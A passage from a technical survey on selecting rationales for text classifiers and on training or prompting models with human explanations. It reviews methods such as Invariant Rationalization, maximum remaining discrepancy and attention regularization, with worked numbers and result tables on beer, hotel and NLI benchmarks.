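Here Z is the selected text, H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading Z. For two equally common labels, a cue that is right a share q of the time carries

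I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. In the two-cue example, the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training and carries 0.53 bits. The real cue is right 80% of the time and carries 0.28. If the length limit allows only one of them, the criterion selects the shortcut. Allowing more words doesn't help, because the two cues together carry 0.64 bits and the extractor would take both.

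A rationale that consists of the shortcut can be faithful, but it is not plausible.

### Invariant Rationalization

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, add a condition based on invariant risk minimization. Once we know the selected words, knowing which environment the text came from must not help to predict the label. In symbols, Y ⊥ E | Z, where E is the environment. The method works as follows:

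1. The extractor selects the words Z.
2. A shared predictor, the same for all environments, predicts the label from Z. Its lowest achievable loss is L_i.
3. An environment-aware predictor receives Z and the identity of the environment. Its lowest achievable loss is L_e.
4. The extractor learns to minimize L_i + λh(L_i − L_e), where h is a function that grows with the gap, such as h(t) = t.

The environment-aware predictor can always ignore its extra input, so L_e should not exceed L_i. If the two are equal, knowing the environment does not improve the prediction and the condition holds. Training alternates between the players, and the extractor in effect cooperates with the shared predictor and competes with the environment-aware one.

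#### A worked case

In the earlier example with two equally large sources, the shortcut was right 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other, while the real cue was right 80% of the time in both. Suppose these sources are the environments and the extractor may select one word. The table gives the losses in bits, with an uninformative word for comparison.

| Selected word | Shared predictor's loss | Environment-aware predictor's loss | Gap | Extractor's total if λ = 20 |
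|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.469 | 0.448 | 0.021 | 0.887 |
| Real cue | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 |
| Uninformative word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

The environment-aware predictor can adjust its confidence in the shortcut to each environment, which lowers its loss slightly. Because this reduction is small, the real cue has the lowest total only if the penalty weight λ is above about 12.

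A difference between environments in how common the relevant evidence is can change the shortcut's reliability. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a reviewer's overall verdict partly results from the smell rating. If favourable remarks about smell rise from 50% to 60% of reviews, a favourable verdict predicts a good smell rating 93% of the time instead of 90%. The remarks about smell still predict the rating equally well.

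#### Punctuation and beer reviews

To test Invariant Rationalization, Chang and colleagues added commas and full stops to film reviews as an artificial shortcut. The added mark matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% and 30% of the time in the test data. The original extractor-predictor design selected the added marks in 78% of test reviews and labeled 72% of the reviews correctly. Invariant Rationalization never selected the marks and labeled 87% correctly.

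The researchers deliberately trained on beer reviews whose ratings for different aspects were most alike. The extractor selected 20 words per review, and they measured the overlap with human-marked text by F1, which combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the extractor found. Compared with the original design, F1 rose from 12 to 53 for appearance, from 34 to 43 for aroma and from 22 to 48 for palate. Validation accuracy rose by less than four points in each case, so it would have been a poor guide to rationale quality.

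Chang's group says the method can exclude unwanted features without knowing them in advance. But to create their beer environments, they sorted reviews by how well the ratings of other aspects predicted the target rating, which could not be done with smell ratings alone.

With only one known environment, the two predictors have the same information, so the gap is always zero and the method reduces to the mutual information criterion. Later methods therefore work with a single dataset and change the test that a selection has to pass.

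### Necessity and sufficiency

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, score each selected word by whether the label depends on it. The score is the probability that the label would be y with the word selected and something else without it, if the other selections stayed the same. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so the researchers use a lower bound:

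score_j ≥ max[0, P(y | z) − P(y | z without word j)]

The predictor supplies both probabilities. The training objective then rewards selections whose words have high scores:

min L(y, ŷ) + λδ(z) − μ · mean_j log(score_j + 1)

L is the prediction loss, and δ penalizes long selections. Testing every selected word would be slow, so the mean covers a random sample of them.

The method should work because a shortcut becomes redundant once the selection includes the real reasons. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the label depended on two features, and a third was a noisy copy of the first. The two real features together had the highest average score, both on data like the training data and on data with different correlations between features.

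This reasoning does not apply to the two-cue example, because the real cue leaves some doubt that the shortcut can reduce. Suppose the extractor has selected both cues and both point to the right label, which the predictor gives a probability of 97%. The probability falls to 80% without the shortcut but only to 90% without the real cue, so the shortcut scores 0.17 and the real cue 0.07. Leaving words out shows what the predictor depends on, and a predictor trained on biased data depends on the shortcut.

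### Judging what the rationale leaves out

Two other criteria start from an assumption about how labels arise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, suppose that someone assigns a beer's smell label after reading a review's comments about smell. Comments about taste correlate with that label only because a good brand tends to produce beers that both smell and taste good. Once we know what the review says about smell, its comments about taste add no information about the label. In causal-graph terms, the smell comments d-separate the taste comments from the label.

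A complete rationale should therefore leave nothing useful in the unselected words. The minimum conditional dependence criterion asks the extractor to bring the prediction from the selected words Z close to the prediction from the full text X:

min D_KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z))

A single predictor estimates both distributions and trains on full texts as well as selections. The usual penalties keep the selection short and continuous.

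Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, reverse the comparison and look at the remaining text, X₋Z. Taking away the real reasons should change the prediction, but taking away a shortcut or an irrelevant word should not. Their criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy, is

max D_KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X₋Z))

This is close to comprehensiveness, the deletion measure described earlier, but the extractor now trains on it.

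#### The three criteria on one example

Both papers use a small numerical example. A brand is equally likely to be good or bad. Comments about smell and comments about taste each match the brand's quality 90% of the time, and the smell label matches the smell comments 90% of the time, so the taste comments match the smell label 75.6% of the time. We can use these figures to calculate each criterion's score for a selection, again in bits.

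| Selected text | Mutual information (higher is better) | Conditional dependence (lower is better) | Remaining discrepancy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell comments | 0.531 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Taste comments | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Irrelevant words | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |

Under the mutual information criterion, an extractor that starts with irrelevant words can raise its score by switching to the taste comments, and it may get stuck there. Under the 2024 criterion, the taste comments score no higher than irrelevant words, so only switching to the smell comments helps. A penalty such as the one in Invariant Rationalization could make shortcuts and irrelevant words score equally badly only at exactly the right strength, which would be a λ of about 25 in the earlier worked case.

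The first two columns rank the selections identically, and they always will if the probabilities are exact. The average divergence in the second column then equals H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X), and H(Y | X) does not depend on the selection, so minimizing conditional dependence in this form is the same as maximizing mutual information. Any advantage of minimizing conditional dependence has to come from training, in which the predictor also learns from full texts and the extractor receives a different signal.

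The smell comments come first in all three columns, as the assumption also implies. If the taste comments are related to the label only through the smell comments, they cannot carry more information about the label than the smell comments do. Selecting by mutual information would then also give the correct result, unless the length limit allows a short shortcut but not a longer reason. Liu and colleagues (2024) accept that real reasons usually carry at least as much information as shortcuts, and they present their criterion mainly as a way to make the search easier.

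#### When the label shapes the text

The 2023 paper assumes that the label has no causal effect on the words of the text, and both criteria can fail if that is wrong. The assumption is reasonable when people label existing texts, but SNLI's crowdworkers wrote their hypotheses to fit a label, so the label was one of the causes of the word "sleeping".

The same happens in the two-cue example, because the shortcut remains informative even after we know the real cue. Removing the shortcut produces a discrepancy of 0.36 bits, while removing the real cue produces only 0.10 bits, so the 2024 criterion would select the shortcut here too. The assumption is debatable even for beer reviews. In Chang's account, the smell rating partly determines the overall verdict, which would make the verdict a consequence of the label.

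The 2024 method also gives up the original guarantee that a label depends only on the selected words. Its predictor trains on full texts and on the text left after the selected words are removed, but never on the selected words alone, so its labels can depend on anything in the text. Restoring the guarantee would require training another predictor on the selections. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) also looks for an alternative to mutual information, by examining how a model uses its input.

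### Shortcuts that the extractor creates

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the extractor can create a shortcut even if the data contain none. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and every review contains both commas and full stops, so the presence of either gives no information about the label. The extractor reads the whole review and selects a comma if it is positive and a full stop if it is negative. The predictor then learns that commas mean "positive". The selected mark carries one bit of information about the label, the maximum possible, so the predicted labels can be perfect even though the rationales are worthless.

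For one review with a positive rating for appearance, the original design selected only a full stop and still predicted the right label. The full stop was the predictor's only input, but the extractor had processed the whole review and could convey its own prediction through what it selected.

Researchers had noticed this problem before and called it degeneration. In a 2023 experiment, Liu and colleagues initialized the extractor so that its selections already hinted at the label. As they made the hint stronger, the original design's F1 for palate fell from 43 to 11 and then to 9, while its label accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. With minimum conditional dependence, F1 stayed between 61 and 63. That method's training process seems to help with degeneration, even though its criterion is theoretically equivalent to mutual information.

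In another experiment in the 2025 paper, the researchers removed accuracy from the extractor's objective, so it selected about 10% of each review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments still got about 95% of the training labels right. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right on the same fragments, which suggests they contained little real sentiment.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The first predictor did poorly on validation reviews, so it had probably memorized its training examples. Training an extractor without an accuracy goal also does not reward it for encoding the label. The second predictor had never been trained on fragments, so its 58% may understate how much sentiment they contained.

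#### An adversarial test and a correction

To find such false cues, Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a second extractor that learns to select words that make the predictor give the wrong label. For two labels coded as 0 and 1, the attacker minimizes

H_c(1 − Y, f(Z_A))

where Z_A is the attacker's selection, f is the predictor and H_c is the cross-entropy loss. If commas mean "positive" to the predictor, the attacker only has to select a comma from a negative review. If the predictor depends on real praise, most negative reviews will offer little for the attacker to use.

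The correction trains the predictor to give both labels equal probability when it sees the attacker's selection:

min H_c(Y, f(Z)) + H_c([½, ½], f(Z_A))

Training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the other two components. Once commas no longer affect the predictor, selecting them does not help the extractor.

Some reviews contain both praise and criticism, so the attacker may find real reasons for the other label. The researchers analyse a simplified case in which a positive phrase occurs at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. Even with the correction, the predictor still learns to give "positive" a probability of at least 75% when the phrase appears.

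The correction reduced the success rate of attacks on the original design from very high to about half, but the predictor had trained for exactly that outcome, so the rationales are better evidence of the correction's effect. With about 10% of words selected, the correction raised the original design's F1 from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service. F1 also rose in the other eight beer settings, sometimes by only a point or two. Each text result comes from a single random seed, so the small gains may be due to chance.

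### Overlap with human-marked words

In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared several methods on hotel reviews and on beer reviews whose correlations they had not weakened. The extractors were small recurrent networks. The table shows their F1 against the human-marked words when they selected about 10% of the text.

| Method | Beer: appearance | Beer: aroma | Beer: palate | Hotel: location | Hotel: service | Hotel: cleanliness |
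|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 43.1 | 35.6 |
| Invariant Rationalization | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 | – | – | – |
| Minimum conditional dependence | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 44.7 | 35.9 |
| Maximum remaining discrepancy | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 54.4 | 46.3 | 36.6 |

Maximum remaining discrepancy was the best of these four throughout, though a method that adds noise to the selected words reached 37.6 for hotel cleanliness. On hotel reviews, maximum remaining discrepancy led the original design by only one to three points. The original design had a low average for aroma, but its five training runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.7.

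Invariant Rationalization appears to do worse than the method it was meant to improve, but its scores come from another group's experiments, in which the original design scored only 23.6, 37.6 and 24.0 on the three beer aspects. In the 2024 rerun, the original design scored 36 points higher on appearance, a larger gain than any new criterion adds in the table. Differences in setup can therefore matter more than the choice of criterion.

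The selection length also limits the scores. People marked 18.5% of the words for beer appearance, so an extractor that selects 10% cannot score much above 70 even if every choice is right. A score of 65.7 is close to that limit. For hotel location, where people marked 8.5% of the words, the limit is about 92 and the best method scores far below it. The beer scores also barely measure the quality of rationales for negative labels, because only 13 of the 936 reviews marked for appearance are negative.

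The necessity-and-sufficiency method appears only in a comparison that uses BERT as the underlying model, again with about 10% of words selected. The scores for the first three methods come from Zhang's experiments.

| Method, with BERT | Beer: appearance | Beer: aroma |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 25.2 | 32.0 |
| Invariant Rationalization | 36.7 | 33.2 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 39.0 | 49.1 |
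| Maximum remaining discrepancy | 54.6 | 55.1 |

Maximum remaining discrepancy did worse at selecting words with BERT, a pretrained model, than with the small networks. The 2023 paper reports an even larger effect for beer appearance on the subset with weaker correlations. The original design's F1 fell from 72.3 with a small network to 14.7 with BERT, while minimum conditional dependence rose from 80.1 to 87.1. The paper warns that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to training settings, and says the reason is unknown.

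The adversarial correction is missing from both tables because the 2025 paper's beer scores are not comparable. Its beer experiments used the subset with weaker correlations.

### Tests on shifted data

High overlap on reviews from the same websites does not show that the labels stay accurate under a shift. Besides Chang's test on film reviews, the main test is by Zhang and colleagues, who added a comma or full stop to the first sentence of beer reviews. The mark matched the label 80% of the time in the training and validation data, and the test reviews had no added marks. The table gives label accuracy and F1 on the test reviews, and how often the extractor selected the added marks in the validation reviews.

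| Method | Aroma: accuracy | Aroma: F1 | Aroma: marks selected | Palate: accuracy | Palate: F1 | Palate: marks selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 79.0% | 18.4 | 97.4% | 72.0% | 18.6 | 55.7% |
| Invariant Rationalization | 84.0% | 27.9 | 40.3% | 76.5% | 22.5 | 7.2% |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 85.0% | 37.8 | 37.9% | 73.0% | 23.8 | 3.0% |

The necessity-and-sufficiency method selected the fewest added punctuation marks and had the highest F1 on both aspects, but Invariant Rationalization predicted more labels correctly for palate. This shift is milder than Chang's because the shortcut disappears instead of pointing to the wrong label. The added punctuation has no meaning in the review, so success here may not carry over to shortcuts made of ordinary words, such as praise for another aspect.

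The papers on minimum conditional dependence, maximum remaining discrepancy and the adversarial correction report no text experiment in which a shortcut disappears or reverses. Their evidence is the overlap between the words the model selects and the words people marked. In the earlier out-of-domain tests, some models that select words before predicting a label lost considerable accuracy, so label accuracy on new data needs to be tested separately.

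### Use with large language models

These experiments used small networks or BERT-sized models. The 2023 and 2024 papers leave large language models to future work, and the 2025 paper includes one comparison, with Llama-3.1-8B. Llama scored an F1 of 16 to 21 on the three beer aspects when given two examples in the prompt, and 50 to 60 after fine-tuning on the labels. The original design with the adversarial correction scored 58 to 67 when it selected about 10% of the words.

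On hotel reviews, the better Llama version matched the corrected design for location and scored about five or six points higher for service and cleanliness. Llama also chose how much text to select, while the researchers set the length for the other methods. Llama is a small model by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence of what today's models could do.

In one of its mistakes, Llama was asked about a beer's appearance but quoted praise for the balance of flavours and the remark "overall, a good beer". The same correlated comments also cause extractors to make mistakes.

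The 2024 and 2025 papers also suggest using a small extractor to clean training data for a large model. The extractor would keep only the words relevant to the label, so the large model would be less exposed to biases in the rest of the text. Neither paper tests this idea. It depends on the extractor finding the real reasons for the label, because an extractor that had learned a shortcut would delete those reasons and keep the shortcut.

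## Training and prompting with human explanations

A label gives the right answer but not the reason for it. Suppose a training pair has the premise that a girl is waving at a passing truck, the hypothesis "The girl is sleeping" and the label "contradiction". A model could learn to predict that label from the waving in the premise or just from the word "sleeping" in the hypothesis. A human explanation such as "She cannot wave at a truck while asleep" points to the waving.

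Researchers train models on human explanations in the hope that the models will rely on the features people use and keep agreeing with people when a shortcut stops working. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the thesis that presents e-SNLI, gives the same motivation.

A model can't necessarily use an explanation that identifies the causal feature. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) tested this on an artificial task. The label depended on which of two integers occurred more often in the input, and the shortcut was the same, equally easy comparison for a different pair of integers. Only explanations with the full information helped the model. Explanations that identified just the causal feature did not help, even when the shortcut was uncorrelated with that feature.

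### Small and large training sets

Ross and colleagues ran the most thorough early test on real text. They trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters, two each from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families. One version of each model learned only labels, and another learned to write the label followed by the human explanation. Both versions trained on the same SNLI pairs and differed only in whether they learned from explanations, whereas Yang and colleagues compared two datasets that both had explanations. Ross and colleagues used training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 pairs and repeated each comparison with five random seeds.

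They used HANS, the hand-edited pairs described earlier, and two hard subsets of SNLI's test set to measure reliance on shortcuts. One contains pairs that a classifier gets wrong when given only the hypothesis. The other has 333 pairs in which words such as "sleeping" appear with a label other than their usual one.

With little training data, explanations generally made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust. With more data, explanations lowered accuracy on the hard subsets for most models, though not for BART-Large. The T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations at every training set size. Within each family, the larger model usually gained more or lost less.

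The table shows BART-Large's results with 1,000 training pairs. The last two columns give the change in percentage points from training on labels alone.

| Test | Labels only | With explanations | With shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test set | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Edited pairs | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Pairs where the hypothesis misleads | 73.7% | +1.6 | −1.8 |
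| Pairs where common shortcuts mislead | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |

These gains are small, and on HANS the model did little better than guessing with or without explanations. Across all the settings, the effect of explanations on HANS correlated only weakly (0.27) with their effect on the edited pairs, so neither effect reliably predicts the other.

#### Does the content matter?

Explanations could help merely as regularization, by giving the model more to learn, which can keep it from overfitting the labels. In that case, any text might work. To test this, Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched their pairs. BART-Large did worse with shuffled explanations than with none on every test except HANS, so the content matters on most tests. For T5-Large, shuffled explanations raised accuracy on HANS by 3.0 points, while the real ones lowered it by 1.1 points. An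 improvement on HANS is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from the content of the explanations.

*Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) found that the content of explanations mattered less in another task, identifying how two things mentioned in a text are related. Human explanations gave fine-tuned models only small and unstable gains. They helped more when the language model's parameters stayed fixed, but corrupted explanations then did about as well once the researchers had searched for effective replacement words.

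#### Explaining right and wrong answers

The researchers also compared kinds of explanation on a multiple-choice commonsense dataset. For a question about where to get a dog if you don't have one, a positive explanation explains why "pet store" is right, a negative one explains why the other options are wrong, and a combined one does both. The table shows the change in test accuracy after training on 1,000 examples.

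| Model | Labels only | Positive | Negative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Base | 32.4% | 0.0 | −3.5 | −1.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 30.6% | +2.3 | +0.9 | +2.6 |
| BART-Large | 48.3% | +2.2 | −4.1 | −2.3 |
| T5-Large | 60.4% | +1.2 | −1.1 | +1.0 |

Explanations of the right answer (positive explanations) worked better than explanations of the wrong answers (negative explanations) for all four models. On the hard subset, BART-Large gained 2.2 points with positive explanations and lost 3.7 with negative ones. Ross and colleagues suggest that positive explanations help because they stay closer to the topic of the right answer.

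Length is another possible cause, since the negative explanations averaged 60 tokens and the positive ones 29. A longer explanation reduces the label's share of the usual training loss. The researchers tried to rule out length by cutting the longer kinds of explanation to 96 tokens, and BART-Large still did worse with them. But that limit leaves a 60-token explanation unchanged, so the check hardly equalized the lengths.

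### Planted cues

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) created shortcuts by selecting 1,000 training examples from each dataset so that a cue, such as a plural first noun, appeared in every example with one label and in none with the other. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write either the label alone or an explanation followed by the label. In the 500 test examples, the cue was not linked to the label.

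The tasks were checking claims (CREAK), natural language inference (a two-label version of e-SNLI), choosing the more sensible of two sentences (ComVE) and detecting offensive posts (SBIC). The table averages the results for four cues: the length of the input, the tense of its first verb, a plural first noun, and membership in a cluster of similar texts. The correlation is between the model's predictions and the cue, so a lower value is better.

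| Task and training | Accuracy without a planted cue | Accuracy with a planted cue | Correlation with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK, labels only | 84.2% | 69.1% | 0.54 |
| CREAK, explanations | 85.0% | 79.1% | 0.23 |
| e-SNLI, labels only | 91.6% | 71.4% | 0.49 |
| e-SNLI, explanations | 89.2% | 84.4% | 0.18 |
| ComVE, labels only | 97.0% | 91.9% | 0.14 |
| ComVE, explanations | 95.6% | 91.7% | 0.10 |
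| SBIC, labels only | 79.0% | 68.4% | 0.37 |
| SBIC, explanations | 75.0% | 70.8% | 0.29 |

(The SBIC averages are calculated from the results for the four cues. The paper prints slightly lower accuracies, and a correlation of 0.16 instead of 0.29.)

Explanations helped most on CREAK and e-SNLI, where the label-only model relied heavily on the planted cues. On ComVE, that model had hardly learned the cues, so there was little to correct. Without a planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. The drop was much larger for the smallest GPT-3 model, which lost an average of 13.2 points without a cue and gained only 1.8 with one.

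The cue also had to be strong. When the researchers varied one cue's strength on e-SNLI, explanations helped only when the cue's correlation with the label was above about 0.8. A cue that errs equally often in both directions has that correlation if it is right 90% of the time, like the shortcut in the two-cue example.

Ludan and colleagues also swapped explanations among CREAK and e-SNLI examples with the same label. These irrelevant explanations still raised accuracy by 2.9 points over labels alone, compared with 10.3 for the real ones. In contrast, Ross's shuffled explanations were mostly harmful. The results may differ because Ludan's group kept each explanation consistent with the label, which Ross's group does not mention doing.

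Model-written explanations also helped. Given ten human-written examples and the correct labels, GPT-3 wrote explanations for the rest of the training set. Training on these raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

### Why both results can hold

A perfect planted cue fits every training label as well as the real reason does, so the explanations are the main evidence about which one the model should use. SNLI's natural shortcuts are imperfect, so its training set already includes examples where they give the wrong label, and a larger training set has more of them. Explanations therefore add less on SNLI, but the model still has to use part of its training to learn to write them.

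Only Ludan's models wrote the explanation before the label, so in Ross's experiments explanations could affect the label only through what the model had learned in training.

The two groups' results overlap more than their main findings suggest. Both found benefits with 1,000 examples, and Ludan's group did not try larger training sets. When Ludan's group tested small BART and T5 models like those in Ross's study, explanations weakened the link between predictions and the cue but did not raise accuracy. Neither group compared the two orders or tested a planted cue with much more data, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

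Both studies also measured robustness only through labels, not through the quality of the explanations.

### Steering attention towards marked words

Explanations can also guide a model without becoming part of its output. Models such as BERT compute attention weights, which control how much information they take from each word. Attention regularization adds a penalty during training when these weights differ from the words people marked. In Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, the loss is

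L = L_task(y, ŷ) + L_attention(a, â)

The first term compares the label y with the prediction ŷ. In the second, a_i is 1 if people marked token i and 0 if they did not, and â_i is the token's attention weight in the model's last layer. The comparison uses binary cross-entropy, which for n tokens is

L_attention = −(1/n) Σ_i [a_i log â_i + (1 − a_i) log(1 − â_i)]

This penalty falls as the model shifts attention from words that people left unmarked to words they marked. The model uses these marks only in training, so new inputs don't need them.

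Free-text explanations can supply the marks too. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, marked every word of an NLI pair that also occurred in its explanation, except common words such as "the". For the swing pair, the explanation "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother" would mark "child", "woman", "daughter" and "mother". The method loses the argument that connects these words, but it still directs the model away from accidental features. It improved results on SNLI and other NLI data.

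A related method, explanation regularization, trains a model so that its attributions, which estimate how much each word affects the output, match the words humans marked. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained models on short film reviews and tested them on Amazon, IMDB, Yelp and other film reviews. No measure on the training domain, including how well attributions matched human marks, correlated with accuracy on the new domains, so teaching a model to highlight the right words does not guarantee accurate labels there.

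The choice of training method may matter. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) tested its explanation-based training method on three datasets with strong spurious correlations. The method did better than both training without explanations and gradient regularization, a form of attribution regularization.

#### Results within and across domains

Kamp and colleagues applied attention regularization to BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, all with 110 to 160 million parameters. They used 14 versions of six tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and e-SNLI, and trained each model three times per version. Average F1 rose in about half of the 56 combinations of model and task version. The 95% interval for the change in F1 lay entirely above zero in only ten combinations, five of them with BERT, and entirely below zero in six. These intervals are rough because each is based on only three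 runs.

One task was built to test distribution shift. Models had to decide whether a sentence contained an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage, and the test sentences came either from the training topics or from new ones.

| Model | Same topics: F1 | Change with regularization | New topics: F1 | Change with regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.8 | +1% | 69.2 | +14% |
| ModernBERT | 73.3 | +1% | 70.2 | −3% |
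| Pythia | 74.1 | −7% | 71.2 | −7% |
| GPT-Neo | 67.7 | −1% | 67.4 | −3% |

For BERT, regularization reduced the gap between old and new topics from about 12 points to 3, as intended, but none of the other three models improved on new topics. BERT had lost by far the most on new topics without regularization, so it had the most to recover. On e-SNLI, which has half a million training pairs, F1 stayed the same for two models and fell by 1% to 2% for the others.

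#### Do more informative rationales help more?

Kamp and colleagues expected regularization to help most when the marked words were enough to predict the label. They measured this by sufficiency, defined here as the drop in the correct label's probability when the model sees only the marked words, so a low score should indicate an informative rationale. Across six tasks, BERT tended to gain more when sufficiency scores were lower, but the correlation of −0.49 was far from statistically significant. The other models showed little or no such relation.

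For individual texts, the researchers found the reverse of what they expected: BERT and GPT-Neo were right more often on texts with high sufficiency scores. They conclude that sufficiency reflects how the marked words interact with the rest of the text. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a score above 0.5 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which makes its prediction correct. The results therefore show that sufficiency is a poor way to choose rationales for training, but not that informative rationales are less useful.

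### Rationales in the training of larger models

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, tested larger models on language-understanding tasks such as detecting a writer's stance. They collected 34 Chinese datasets and about 250,000 rationales. A commercial language model, not people, wrote the rationales after seeing the correct labels, and the researchers then filtered and revised them.

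They compared training on labels alone with four ways of adding rationales. The model could learn to write the rationale before the label or after it. It could also learn labels and rationales as separate outputs for the same input, with either one average loss for all tokens or separate losses. The method with separate losses, called Align, minimizes

L = (average loss per label token) + (average loss per rationale token)

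This gives labels and rationales equal weight regardless of the rationales' length, which avoids the imbalance described earlier. The table shows average accuracy on five kinds of task for three sizes of Qwen1.5. Models trained to write the rationale first also did so during testing, and the others answered directly.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
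| Rationale, then label | 61.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Separate outputs, one loss | 70.5% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Separate outputs, separate losses (Align) | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Align was the only method that beat training on labels alone at every model size, and its advantage was below half a point for the two larger models. The usual practice of adding a rationale before or after the label always lowered accuracy. However, Align teaches labels and rationales as separate outputs, so its labels can improve even if its rationales play no part in producing them.

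Without Align training, reasoning before answering made no difference to the smallest model's accuracy but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's from 78.4% to 80.3%. After Align training, it lowered accuracy by 11.5 points for the smallest model and 3.7 for the largest. Shi and colleagues examined cases in which the 7-billion-parameter model failed with reasoning but succeeded without it, and found that most of the errors came from misreading the text rather than from faulty logic. A rationale that goes through the whole text gives a model with weak reading comprehension more chances to misread something.

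The benefit was larger on types of task left out of training. Averaged over four such tasks, the smallest model scored 35.8% after training on labels and 43.9% with Align. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.2% and 74.3%, from a single run each. The gain from rationales thus shrank with model size here too, whereas Ross and Ludan found that larger models benefited more. Shi's models were learning from many tasks at once, and the larger ones already did well with labels alone.

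### Explanations in prompts

With current models, putting explanations in the prompt is often easier than retraining. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* compared explanations written by humans, the tested model, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. Each prompt contained six solved examples that the tested model had got wrong when prompted without examples. The table averages accuracy over GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and two Llama models.

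| Task | Examples only | Own explanations | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| e-SNLI | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Causal judgment | 61.9% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.4% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% | 76.5% |

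Prompts with explanations from other models greatly improved results on the sarcasm and logic tasks. Unlike the examples-only prompts, these prompts also told the model to write its own explanation, so part of the gain may come from writing out the reasoning. On the logic task, the model scored 80.6% when asked to reason step by step without any examples.

Human explanations were available for only two tasks. They lowered accuracy on the commonsense questions by 1.8 points. On e-SNLI they barely changed the average, but Llama-70B gained 7 points and Mistral-7B lost 7. The e-SNLI test had only 168 pairs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

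The largest loss was on e-SNLI, where o3-mini's explanations cut Llama-70B's accuracy from 73.5% to 43.5%. This may be because o3-mini was instructed to connect the premise to the hypothesis in one sentence without hinting at the label, so its explanations could leave out the reason for the label.

Matching each explanation to its example mattered on e-SNLI. In a test with a different set of examples, accuracy was 76.2% with human explanations and 73.7% with the examples alone. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one written for another, randomly chosen pair, accuracy fell to about 66%, worse than with no explanations. On the commonsense questions, the same replacement made almost no difference (77.4% and 77.6%), and both results were below the 80.4% for examples alone. Explanations from a different dataset lowered accuracy on all six tasks, by 3 to 11 points.

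#### Do more faithful explanations help more?

The study scored the faithfulness of the models' own explanations in two ways. The first score averages three checks, such as whether the model's answer changes when someone rewrites the explanation to support another answer. The second uses a single check of this kind that edits the explanation as little as possible. The researchers then filled the prompts with the examples whose explanations scored highest or lowest.

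Across all six tasks, choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about one point over a random choice, and choosing the least faithful lowered it by about four. But these averages depend heavily on mathematics, where choosing the least faithful explanations by the second score lowered accuracy by 38 points. The table omits mathematics and includes, where available, the accuracy with the same examples but no explanations.

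| Choice of examples | Without explanations | With the model's own explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9% | 70.9% |
| Most faithful, first score | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| Most faithful, second score | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Least faithful, first score | – | 67.7% |
| Least faithful, second score | – | 73.7% |

The explanations that were least faithful by the second score gave the best result. Choosing examples by faithfulness also selected ones that worked better even without explanations, so the explanations added 0.4 or 2.0 points, compared with 3.0 for randomly chosen examples. The low result for the explanations that were least faithful by the first score comes mostly from one model on the commonsense questions. The two scores also conflicted on about half of the explanations.

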